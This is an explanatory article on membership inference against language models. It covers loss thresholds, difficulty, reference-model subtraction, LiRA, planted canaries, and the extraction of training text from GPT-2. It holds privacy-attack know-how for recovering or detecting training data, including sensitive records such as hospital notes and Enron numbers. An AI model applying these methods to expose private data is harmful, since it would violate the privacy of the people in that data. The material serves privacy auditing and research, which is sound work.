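# Low Token Loss as a Sign of Memorisation in Language Models, and Its Correction by Neighbour Comparison

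## Per-token loss, membership and how a guess is scored

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It learns those probabilities from a very large collection of documents, its training data, which developers seldom publish. Most open releases disclose little more than a total count, according to Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data. A text that was in the training data is a member, any other text is a non-member, and the model being examined is the target model. Early work was mostly about privacy. Newer studies more often concern copyright, or test questions that have leaked into training data, according to the review *SoK* by Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024).

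Training on a text tends to make it more predictable to the model, which is the usual evidence that the text was in the training data. But plenty of text is predictable even to a model that wasn't trained on it. Around 2021, researchers began trying to correct for this by using a second model, and in 2023 others tried comparing a text with slightly altered copies of itself, called neighbours.

### The loss on a text

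A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position it takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The per-token loss of a text x with T tokens is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came:

L(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

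With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Lower loss means that the model finds the text more predictable.

If each word in "The cat sat down" is one token, a model might give "The" a probability of 0.10 as the first word, "cat" 0.02 after "The", "sat" 0.25 after "The cat", and "down" 0.20 after "The cat sat". The negative logarithms are 2.303, 3.912, 1.386 and 1.609. They add up to 9.210, so the per-token loss is 9.210 / 4, or about 2.303 nats. More than two fifths of the total comes from "cat" alone, so one surprising word can decide the result for a short text.

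Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is e^2.303, or 10, which is the perplexity of a uniform choice among ten tokens. Perplexity ranks texts in the same order as loss. A drop of 0.02 nats in loss lowers perplexity by about 2%, here from 10 to 9.8.

### Why training on a text lowers its loss

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, in small steps. Each step computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, give a first-order formula for the result. If a step of size η uses text x, the loss on any text y falls by approximately

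η ∇L(y) · ∇L(x)

If y is x, the product is the squared length of the gradient, which cannot be negative. A small enough step on a text therefore lowers the loss on that text, unless the gradient is zero. For a different text, the effect depends on how closely the two gradients align. Two physics papers share notation and stock phrases, so a step on one will usually lower the loss on the other.

In practice, any single text changes the weights very little. Each training step uses a whole batch of texts, some of which move the weights in other directions, and later steps can undo the change. The German-English model of Droste and colleagues trained on about 25 million tokens per step, for nearly 800,000 steps in its main stage. A page of a thousand tokens made up one part in 25,000 of a single step.

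The formula also shows why a fall in loss is not in itself evidence of membership. A model trained on a physics paper learns partly what physics papers are generally like, which lowers its loss on papers it has never seen. Only what it learns about that paper's own wording can reveal that the paper was in the training data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) inserted documents into the training of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that papers they had held out also became more predictable.

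### Difficulty and the membership effect

To separate the two kinds of learning, compare the model with a twin: the same model, trained in the same way on the same data, but without the text. The loss of the twin on the text is the text's difficulty. The membership effect is how far training on the text lowered the loss below that level. For a member, then,

loss = difficulty − membership effect

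and for a non-member the effect is zero and the loss is simply the difficulty.

Loss alone can be a misleading sign of membership, as an invented example shows. A weather bulletin written yesterday in stock phrases is a non-member with a loss of 1.2 nats. A private letter has a difficulty of 3.4 nats, but its loss is 3.1 because the model trained on it. This membership effect of 0.3 nats is large, but the letter still looks far less like a member than the bulletin because its loss is higher.

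The method of comparing models trained with and without a given example comes from work on classifiers. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied it to language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, using the share of next tokens predicted correctly instead of loss. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. For each document, they subtracted the average accuracy of the roughly 300 models that had not trained on it from that of the roughly 100 that had. The difference was largest for documents of medium difficulty. It was small for the hardest documents, which were often badly formatted or in foreign languages, because even the models that had trained on them failed to learn them.

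Averages of this kind describe a training method, but a person with one finished model wants to know about that model. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the effect for a single training run, as the difference between a text's log-likelihood with and without that text in the training data. Only one of the two can be observed, since a given run either included the text or did not. The paper's own method estimates an average over a batch of texts instead, and does not estimate the effect for single texts. *TRAP* (2026) examines a design that needs less compute, with one model trained on a random half of the data and a second on the other half. The difference between them is an unbiased estimate of the effect of including a text, but a noisy one, because it also includes chance effects of the split and of training. Every correction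 of raw loss is in some way a substitute for the log-likelihood that cannot be observed.

### Overfitting, memorisation, extraction

Overfitting is a property of a model and its whole dataset. An overfitted model does better on its training texts than on comparable held-out texts. After 60 passes over their data, Zhang and colleagues' models predicted 44% of tokens correctly on their training web pages and 28% on held-out ones. If the training texts are chosen at random, the two groups are equally difficult on average, so the gap in average loss is the average effect of membership. Consistent with this, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) found in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that the ratio of test loss to training loss was a good guide to how well membership inference would work, though they studied image and tabular classifiers.

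Here, a model has memorised a text to the extent that the text has a membership effect. Because this definition applies to individual texts, a model with a negligible average gap may still have memorised a few texts strongly. Many authors instead use "memorised" to mean that the model can reproduce the text.

In an extraction test, the tester prompts the model with the beginning of a training text and checks whether the output continues as the original does. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) explains that extraction needs a long enough opening and produces the words themselves, whereas membership inference needs the complete candidate text and gives a yes-or-no answer about whether it was in the training data.

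A model's ability to recite a text and the membership effect of a single copy can each occur without the other. A famous speech may appear thousands of times in the training data. The model can recite it, but removing one copy would change almost nothing, so that copy has next to no membership effect. An obscure letter may have become measurably more predictable through training even though the model is nowhere near able to recite it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found no correlation between extraction and successful membership inference.

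### How often a model meets a text

Language models are trained in stages, starting with pretraining, which is next-token prediction on trillions of tokens of general text. Mid-training has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies the term to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data and a larger share of code, mathematics and instructions. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is a broader term for training an existing model further on a small, narrow dataset, which anyone with the weights can do.

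The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on OLMo 2's successor, lists 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training and another 50 or 100 billion of long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens.

Large models no longer reliably make a single pass, or epoch, over their pretraining data, as early ones mostly did and as many accounts of membership inference still assume. Good human-written text is running short, and *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes a move towards repetition. It gives about four epochs as the widely cited point of diminishing returns and reports up to 12 for Phi-4's synthetic data. Developers also repeat selectively. An example curve in *Olmo 3* drops the worst 40% of web text and repeats the best 5% seven times. Droste and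 colleagues ran their better sources for two to six epochs and one scarce pool of German web pages for 8.4, then typically went back to a single epoch in mid-training. A model may therefore be trained several times on a page that a quality filter ranks highly, and once or never on an ordinary page.

The post-training stage that uses example answers usually makes a few passes over them. Reinforcement learning trains on outputs that the model itself produces, so there is often no fixed text whose membership could be tested. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can make many more passes. Duan and colleagues observe that the earlier studies in which membership inference succeeded mostly involved more than ten epochs. Those results are weak evidence that it would work for a page that appeared once among trillions of training tokens.

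### From a score to a guess

The gradients above explain why loss falls, but the person making the guess usually doesn't have them. The usual assumption is that this person can get the probability of each token in any text they choose, but not the model's weights. Meeus and colleagues call this black-box access, in contrast to white-box access to the weights and no-box access to generated text alone. Open weights are therefore more than enough, and so is a programming interface that reports token probabilities for text the user supplies, but a chat service that returns only its answers is not enough.

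The guesser computes a score from these probabilities, the simplest being the loss, and calls the text a member if the score falls on the member side of a threshold. Papers differ on which side that is. Meeus and colleagues flip the sign of the loss so that a higher score means a member, as do Banaei and colleagues. From here on, a lower score suggests a member, as with the loss itself.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the standard test, which is a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the guesser a training example or a fresh one from the same source. The guesser must say which it is. Both examples come from the same source because a difference in date or topic could otherwise reveal the answer without the guesser using the model.

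The area under the curve (AUC) summarises many rounds of this game without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random member has a lower score than a random non-member, with ties counting half. Suppose three members score 1.8, 2.4 and 3.1, and three non-members score 2.0, 2.9 and 3.5. The member has the lower score in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

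Carlini and colleagues object that average measures such as accuracy hide what matters most for privacy. They imagine one attack that identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members an attack catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag, say, 1% of non-members. Measuring this takes many non-members, because with only a hundred, the threshold depends on a single text.

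Neither measure depends on how common members are among the texts under examination. Carlini and colleagues count that as an advantage, since the share is often unknown. But anyone who has to act on a flag needs the precision, the share of flagged texts that really are members, and precision depends on it heavily. If π is the share of members among the candidates,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

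where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Suppose a score has an AUC of about 0.9, far better than anything usual for pretraining data. A loose threshold catches 70% of members and wrongly flags 10% of non-members; a strict one catches 30% and wrongly flags 1%. The counts below are invented.

| Candidates | Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
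| 1,000 members, 1,000 non-members | loose | 700 | 100 | 87.5% |
| 1,000 members, 1,000 non-members | strict | 300 | 10 | 96.8% |
| 100 members, 10,000 non-members | loose | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 100 members, 10,000 non-members | strict | 30 | 100 | 23.1% |

The AUC is the same in all four rows. In the second pool, even the strict threshold produces more than three false positives for every true positive.

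Most published tests nevertheless use equal numbers of members and non-members. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) argued for judging attacks by precision when members are rare, and *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) makes the same complaint about nearly the whole literature. Jebreel and Sánchez add that many evaluations choose the threshold using the target model's own membership labels, which no real guesser has. When they set the threshold using their own models and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members, a leading attack's precision often fell from near-perfect to much lower. The drop can be steeper on language models. In Banaei and colleagues' OLMo 2 experiment, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate gave 79% precision when half the candidates were members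 and 0.8% when one in 500 was, even though the score used a real twin.

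## 2018–2021: Guessing membership from low loss alone

The simplest way to use the loss is to fix a threshold and call every text whose loss falls below it a member. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues tested this rule on classifiers and regression models in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), and later papers on language models usually credit it to them. In the same paper, which appeared at a conference in 2018, they also proved how much overfitting helps a guesser.

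### Overfitting and the guesser's advantage

Yeom and colleagues score a guesser by its advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Blind guessing scores 0 and perfect guessing scores 1. If members and non-members are equally common, a guesser with advantage a is right (1 + a)/2 of the time.

The guesser in their simplest proof does not even use a threshold. Suppose that the loss ℓ on a text can never exceed some number B. The guesser answers "member" with probability 1 − ℓ/B and "non-member" otherwise, so a text with zero loss always counts as a member and a text with loss B never does. The true-positive rate is then the average of 1 − ℓ/B over members, and the false-positive rate is the same average over non-members. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

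advantage = (average loss on non-members − average loss on members) / B

The difference in brackets is the generalisation gap, the usual measure of overfitting. If a classifier's loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, B is 1 and the advantage is the drop in accuracy from training data to new data.

Per-token loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the next token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. The share of tokens that a model predicts wrongly cannot exceed 100%, so it can replace the loss. For the small models of Zhang and colleagues, this share was 16 percentage points lower on training web pages than on held-out ones. A guesser who used it would have an advantage of 0.16 and be right 58% of the time, even though the models had made 60 passes over the data.

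In their experiments on image classifiers, Yeom and colleagues guessed that an image was a member if its loss was below the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. This test caught more than 99% of members in all three image collections. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its precision was 50.5% on handwritten digits (MNIST), 69.4% on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 87.4% on similar photographs in a hundred classes (CIFAR-100). These figures imply that it also flagged about 97%, 44% and 14% of non-members. An earlier attack, which had to train hundreds of imitation models, had reached precisions of 51.7%, 72–74% and over 99%. The loss test needed only a single query to the model and did nearly as well on the first two collections.

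The theorem concerns averages, and very different models can have the same average. With 1,000 members, training might lower the loss on each by 0.02 nats, or lower it by 2 nats on ten of them and leave the other 990 unchanged. The gap is 0.02 nats either way, so the guesser's advantage is the same. But the second model has strongly memorised ten texts, which cannot be identified from the gap.

A small gap doesn't show that a model is safe either. Yeom and colleagues demonstrated this by rigging the training procedure to add three artificial images for every training image, with the images and their labels computed from the original using secret keys. Anyone who held the keys could recompute the extra images from a candidate and check whether the model gave the expected labels. On handwritten digits, the gap in accuracy never exceeded 0.05, yet the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9 for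 all but the smallest networks. The construction proves that membership inference can succeed without overfitting, although no honest developer would train a model this way.

### Why difficulty hides membership

Two invented texts show how the threshold fails. Text A is an easy non-member with a loss of 2.1 nats. Text B is a hard member whose loss would be 3.9 nats without training on it, but training has lowered it to 3.6. A threshold of 3.0 gets both wrong, since it flags A as a member and clears B. No threshold gets both right, because any value high enough to flag B also flags A. The texts differ in difficulty by 1.8 nats, six times the 0.3-nat effect of training on B. Someone who knew both difficulties could subtract each from the text's loss, which would leave 0 for A and −0.3 for B and correctly identify B as the member.

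The same thing happens across a whole collection. Suppose that difficulty follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the same for members and non-members, and that training lowers the loss on every member by the same amount δ. Then

AUC = Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the ratio of δ to σ matters. If σ is half a nat, an effect of 0.3 nats gives an AUC of 0.66, and a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate catches about 4% of members. That is already poor, and 0.3 nats is generous. In their OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues measured an average effect of about 0.022 nats per token, after pairing each inserted document with a similar one of equal difficulty. With the same spread of difficulty, an effect of that size gives an AUC of 0.51, and the strict threshold catches 1.1% of members where chance would catch 1%.

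Measurements on real models agree with this. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) replaced the yes-or-no label with verified counts of how often a text occurred in the training data. The loss signal stayed flat, within noise, from 1 to 1,000 copies and appeared only above 1,000.

A model's losses can contain evidence of membership that a loss threshold fails to detect. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for 20 epochs on half of a set of one million Wikipedia sentences. A loss threshold correctly identified which half a sentence came from 50.0% of the time. On the same model and sentences, attacks that used other models to estimate each sentence's difficulty were right about 65% of the time.

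When a loss threshold works, it tends to be better at ruling texts out than at identifying members. The same paper tested one on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using 25,000 training images and 25,000 held-out ones. The threshold was right about 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses of membership should have been most reliable, it was right 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it classed as non-members, it was right every time. An image can have a low loss because it is easy or because the model trained on it. A high loss is much stronger evidence of non-membership, because this classifier had learned to label all its training images correctly, so few of them can have kept a high loss.

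Jayaraman and colleagues found an extreme case in a classifier of shopping records. Nearly all members had a loss close to zero, but so did many non-members. About 960 of 10,000 non-members had a loss of exactly zero, so no threshold could bring the false-positive rate below roughly 10%.

High loss is also a less reliable way to rule out membership for a language model than for a classifier. When a classifier fits its training set almost perfectly, few members still have a high loss. Text B was a member of the language model's training set and still had a loss of 3.6 nats after training. If training lowers every loss by only a few hundredths of a nat, a high loss is nearly as weak evidence against membership as a low loss is for it.

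### Planted secrets

One way around the problem is to test a text whose possible alternatives are known. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out that any decent model of English should predict "Mary had a little lamb" better than "correct horse battery staple", even if its training data included the second phrase but not the first. They conclude that a phrase from the training data should be compared with phrases chosen in the same way.

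Their test begins before training. The tester writes a template, such as "The random number is" followed by nine blanks, fills the blanks with random digits and adds the sentence to the training data. Carlini and colleagues call such a planted secret a canary. After training, the tester computes the model's loss on the canary and on every other sentence that the template allows, and sorts them all from lowest to highest. The canary's position in the list is its rank, and its exposure is

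exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

where |R| is the number of possible sentences. With nine digits there are a billion, so exposure runs from 0 to about 29.9. Each additional point halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model would need to reach the secret.

The ranking controls for difficulty because the tester picked the canary at random, with every number equally likely. Some numbers are easier than others for any model to predict, perhaps because they contain repeated digits or resemble dates, and the losses on the alternatives show the range of difficulty that the canary might have had. If the model had never trained on the canary, the canary's rank would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the list. The chance of an exposure of k or more would then be about 1 in 2^k, which is about one in a thousand for k = 10. *The Secret Sharer* gives 1 as the median exposure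 of a canary that the model has not memorised. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026), which still uses the measure, gives the mean as 1/ln 2, or about 1.44.

In the best-known demonstration, the model was a small network of about 600,000 parameters, trained on 5 MB of financial news. The canary, "The random number is 281265017", had the lowest total loss of the billion possibilities, at 14.63 bits. The runner-up, 281265117, differs by one digit and had a loss of 18.56 bits, which makes the planted number about 15 times as probable. The result did not depend on overtraining. In a run on a twentieth of the data, exposure peaked at the tenth epoch, when the loss on held-out text was lowest.

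Much larger training sets weaken the effect. Carlini and colleagues also planted canaries of random words among the billions of word sequences used to train Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. A canary that occurred once had negligible exposure, and one that occurred 10,000 times reached only about 10.

The choice of template is a weak point in canary tests. Carlini and colleagues reported that its exact form made little difference, but *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, found that how strongly a model memorises the secret depends greatly on how much the surrounding text gives away about it. The paper recommends tests with the secret visible, hidden and replaced. This matters more now that, as the paper notes, developers include canary tests in their reports on new models.

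The larger restriction is that exposure needs a list of equally likely alternatives. Some natural secrets, such as credit card and social security numbers, have a fixed format that makes it possible to list them. Carlini and colleagues measured the exposure of ten such numbers that employees of the energy company Enron had sent in emails. Three were exposed enough for a search algorithm to recover them from models trained on those emails. A news article or a chapter of a novel has no such format, so nobody can list the alternatives that the writer was equally likely to produce.

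### Searching GPT-2's output

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, looked for ordinary training text in GPT-2, a model of 1.5 billion parameters released by OpenAI. GPT-2 had made about 12 passes over 40 GB of web text during training. It overfitted little, with a training loss about 10% below its test loss.

The researchers used GPT-2 to generate three sets of 200,000 samples, each 256 tokens long. For the first set, they gave the model an empty prompt and drew each token from the 40 most probable. For the second, they flattened the probabilities at the start and restored them over the first 20 tokens, which produced more varied openings. For the third, they prompted the model with the first five to ten tokens from web pages. They then ranked each set in six ways and took 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each ranking, favouring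 the highest-ranked, for a total of 1,800 candidates. The researchers searched the web for each candidate, and OpenAI checked the candidates against the training data. They confirmed 604 distinct pieces of training text, about a third of the candidates.

Ranking by perplexity alone did worst. The table shows how many of 100 candidates were confirmed for each of four rankings. The other two rankings compared GPT-2 with its own smaller versions, an early form of correction by another model, and between 33 and 58 of their candidates were confirmed.

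| Ranking | Empty prompt | Varied openings | Openings from web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Lowest perplexity in any 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Perplexity relative to compressed size | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Perplexity relative to a lowercased copy | 53 | 22 | 60 |

Most of the false positives under plain perplexity repeated the same phrase over and over, such as "I love you. I love you". After a few repetitions, the model can predict the next one from the preceding text without any memory of the training data, and each further copy lowers the average loss. An otherwise identical model that had never seen the sample would predict it just as well, so membership does not explain the low loss.

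Other samples were real training text but of little interest, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or the MIT software licence, which occurs thousands of times on the web. Many of the 604 confirmed pieces are of this kind, including 54 licences, terms of use and copyright notices. They passed an extraction test, but few of their individual copies in the training data can have had much membership effect. A few samples were more striking, such as a random 87-character string that occurred ten times, all within a single document.

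The table also doesn't show how well each ranking would separate members from non-members in a normal test. All the candidates were GPT-2's own output, which tends to have low loss, and nobody knows how many of the 600,000 samples contained training text that the search missed.

Later work found the same false positives. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) traced only about 20% of low-perplexity stretches of generated text to few enough training documents to review by hand. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) studied models that predict DNA. It took the lowest-perplexity continuation from each of 27 runs. None matched the training data by the paper's standard, and 26 failed its checks for repetitive or overly simple sequences. The true matches had a higher median perplexity than the rest, 1.079 against 1.008, so selecting for low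 perplexity in that setting would tend to favour non-matches.

### Compression and lower case

Carlini and colleagues proposed two corrections that need no second language model. The first uses zlib, a common program for compressing files, which saves space mainly by replacing a repeated string with a reference to its earlier occurrence. The score, as Duan and colleagues write it, is

L(x) / zlib(x)

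where zlib(x) is the compressed size of the text. "I love you" repeated fifty times has a low loss, but it also compresses to almost nothing, so the ratio is no longer low. A text that GPT-2 predicts easily and zlib compresses badly has a low ratio and looks like a member.

Compressed size reflects repetition within a text but little else that makes text easy to predict. The compression program starts afresh on each file, with no stored information about English. Compressed size therefore doesn't reflect that "lamb" is the obvious word after "Mary had a little", or that a weather bulletin consists of stock phrases if each phrase occurs only once. As a result, easy but varied text is still mistaken for memorised text. Consistent with this, the zlib ranking of GPT-2 outputs yielded the most confirmed memorised text, but this was mostly common material such as news headlines and licences. It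 yielded only one random-looking string, while the comparisons with the two smaller models yielded 13 and 10.

The formula also makes longer texts look more like members, because L(x) is an average per token while zlib(x) is the compressed size of the whole text, which grows with length. If two texts each have a loss of 3.0 nats per token, but the shorter compresses to 400 bytes and the longer to 800, the longer one scores half as much only because of its length. The GPT-2 study avoided this problem because all its samples had 256 tokens. Dividing the total loss by the compressed size would remove most of the bias.

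The zlib correction has achieved little on pretraining data. Duan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.513 for plain loss and 0.515 for the zlib score on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, with members and non-members taken from random splits of its training collection. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) still include the zlib score as a baseline in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, where it did worse than plain loss on all three pretraining test sets.

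The second correction divides the model's perplexity on a text by its perplexity on the same text in lower case. If the model has memorised a string with its capitals, lowercasing the string should raise the perplexity sharply and make the ratio low. This comes closer to controlling for difficulty than compression does, because the words, topic and length in words stay the same and both perplexities come from the same model. It was also an early case of comparing a text with an altered copy of itself.

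But lowercasing makes names and the beginnings of sentences look odd in any text, so the ratio falls for non-members too. The size of the fall depends on how many capitals a text has and how predictable they were. As a result, the ranking favoured texts with unusual capitals, such as headlines and error logs. A text with no capitals is identical to its lowercased copy, so its ratio is exactly 1 whether or not the model trained on it.

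## 2021–2022: Subtracting the loss of a reference model

Compressed size and lowercasing each reflect only part of what makes a text easy. Another language model reflects much more, because it has learned grammar, stock phrases and common facts from its own training data. If it has never trained on the text in question, its loss is an estimate of the text's difficulty. A model used in this way is a reference model, and subtracting its loss gives the reference score:

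reference score = L_target(x) − L_ref(x)

Suppose a reference model gives text A a loss of 2.1 nats and text B a loss of 3.9. Subtracting these from the target model's losses of 2.1 and 3.6 gives A a score of 0 and B a score of −0.3. A threshold of −0.15 then classifies B as the member and A as a non-member.

### Difficulty calibration

*On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) turned this subtraction into a general technique called difficulty calibration. The technique takes an example's loss on the target model and subtracts its average loss on one or more reference models, which are trained on data from the same source as the target's. Long and colleagues had used a form of it in 2018, when they picked out examples whose loss differed most between the target and a set of reference models.

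They tested the subtraction on image and tabular classifiers, mostly with a single reference model. It raised the AUC of the loss from 0.676 to 0.731 on the CIFAR-10 photographs and from 0.542 to 0.648 on a set of German credit records. On CIFAR-100, the AUC fell slightly, from 0.911 to 0.903. The CIFAR-100 classifier labelled 94% of its training images correctly but only 37% of new ones. It had overfitted so badly that the raw loss already separated members from non-members, and the reference model mostly added its own errors.

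The formula for the AUC of a loss threshold can be adapted to show when subtraction helps. Suppose that the reference model's loss misses the true difficulty by a normally distributed error with standard deviation τ, and that training lowers the loss on every member by δ. Then

AUC = Φ(δ / (τ√2))

This is the earlier formula with τ in place of σ, the spread of difficulty. Subtraction therefore helps only if the reference model's errors vary less than difficulty does. A constant error doesn't affect the AUC, because it shifts every score equally. If σ is 0.5 nats and τ is 0.2, subtraction raises the AUC for an effect of 0.3 nats from 0.66 to 0.86. But an effect of 0.022 nats, the average that Banaei and colleagues measured in OLMo 2, would give an AUC of 0.7 only if τ were about 0.03, which would require the reference model to predict the difficulty of each text almost perfectly.

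*Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) and *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) point out that subtraction can also give similar scores to members and non-members that the raw loss would have separated. An easy member has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it, so its score is close to 0. A hard non-member also scores about 0, although its high loss would have been good evidence that it was not a member. To address this, the second paper trains a small neural network on both the raw and the corrected scores. The problem is probably less serious for language models, where a high loss is weak evidence against membership.

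### The same subtraction as a likelihood ratio

Many papers call the reference score a likelihood ratio. A model with a per-token loss of L(x) gives a text of T tokens a total probability of e^(−T·L(x)). Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities turns the division into a subtraction:

log [p_ref(x) / p_target(x)] = T × (L_target(x) − L_ref(x))

Dividing by T gives the reference score. If text B has 100 tokens, a score of −0.3 means that the target model gives it e^30, or about ten trillion, times the probability that the reference model does. This ratio is not the odds that B is a member, because small differences per token add up over a long text and two models can differ for many reasons besides membership.

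*Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) applied this ratio to masked language models. These models, such as BERT, fill in hidden words using the words on both sides, so they give no direct probability for a whole text. As a substitute, the researchers hid a random 15% of the tokens, added up the negative log-probabilities the model gave them, and averaged the total over several random choices of tokens. They treated the result as an energy, which means that a text's probability is proportional to e^(−energy). The constant of proportionality is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every text scored by a given model. Subtracting the reference model's energy from the target's therefore leaves every score off by the same unknown amount, which does not change the ranking.

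The targets were versions of ClinicalBERT that other researchers had trained on MIMIC-III, a collection of about 1.2 million hospital records from 46,520 patients. The reference model was PubMed-BERT, trained on about four billion words of medical research literature. On the base model, with held-out MIMIC notes as non-members, the target's loss alone gave an AUC of 0.662, and the corrected score gave 0.900. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the corrected score caught 79.2% of members, up from 15.6% with the loss alone. Earlier studies had found little leakage from masked models, which Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute to those studies using only the loss.

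PubMed-BERT was an imperfect reference because it was trained on research papers, not hospital notes. The mismatch had a limited effect because members and non-members came from the same collection and differed from its training data about equally. When the researchers took non-members from i2b2, another set of medical notes, the improvement over plain loss was much smaller, from 0.812 to 0.881. Plain loss did better in that test than in the first, probably because the two collections differ in ways unrelated to training. When the researchers combined all of a patient's notes, plain loss separated MIMIC patients from i2b2 patients perfectly.

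### LiRA: a distribution for each text

A single reference model gives one estimate of difficulty, with no indication of how far it might be off. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, uses many reference models to estimate a whole distribution. For a text x, it works as follows:

1. Train a large number of models, typically 256, on random halves of a dataset from the same source as the target's training data. About half the models will have trained on x.
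2. Compute each model's score on x. For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues use log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label, because this is closer to a normal distribution than the loss is. Hayes and colleagues, who later trained more than 4,000 language models to run LiRA, used the loss itself.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores of the models that trained on x, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another to the scores of the models that did not, with μ_out and σ_out.
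4. Compute the target model's score on x and divide its probability density under the second distribution by its density under the first.

With the loss as the score, this gives

Λ(x) = N(L(x); μ_out, σ_out²) / N(L(x); μ_in, σ_in²)

where N is the normal density. Carlini and colleagues write the fraction the other way up. In this form, a low value suggests a member, as with the other scores.

Suppose models trained without text B have an average loss of 3.9 nats on it, models trained with it average 3.6, and both standard deviations are 0.1. The target's loss of 3.6 is then three standard deviations below the first average and equal to the second. Λ is e^(−4.5), or about 0.011, so a loss of 3.6 is about 90 times as likely from a model trained with B as from one trained without it. For text A, suppose the averages are 2.1 for models trained without it and 1.9 for models trained with it, with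 the same standard deviations. The target's loss of 2.1 gives a Λ of about 7.4, which is evidence that A was not in the training data.

LiRA's likelihood ratio differs from the one Mireshghallah and colleagues used, which compares the probability of a text under two models. LiRA compares the probability of the target model's score under two hypotheses, that the model trained on the text and that it did not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding this ratio identifies the most members possible at any given false-positive rate. This holds only if the two score distributions are correct, and only among tests that use no information about the model except the score.

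LiRA in this form has an awkward requirement: half the models must train on the text, so the guesser has to know the candidates before training begins. The offline version uses only models trained without the text. It computes how often such a model would have a loss as low as the target's:

P(x) = Φ((L(x) − μ_out) / σ_out)

For text B this is Φ(−3), or about 0.0013. The guesser can train the models in advance and reuse them for any text that was not in their training data. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the offline version caught at most 20% fewer members than the full version when both used the same number of models and had a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

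Offline LiRA differs from plain subtraction because it divides by σ_out. Suppose the loss on a text C is also 0.3 nats below its average for models not trained on C, but varies more from one training run to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.4. B and C have the same reference score, but offline LiRA gives B 0.0013 and C 0.23, because a model not trained on C would have a loss this low almost a quarter of the time.

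Estimating a separate variance for each example has improved LiRA only slightly. On CIFAR-10 with 1,024 models, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% with separate variances, and 7.9% when all examples shared one variance for members and one for non-members. With fewer than 64 models, shared variances worked better, because a variance estimated from a few scores is unreliable.

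The subtraction alone gave most of the benefit on the small GPT-2 model that Carlini and colleagues trained on Wikipedia sentences. The table compares that model with their CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Share of members caught at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-10 classifier | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Loss minus average loss of models trained without the example | 1.3% | 1.1% |
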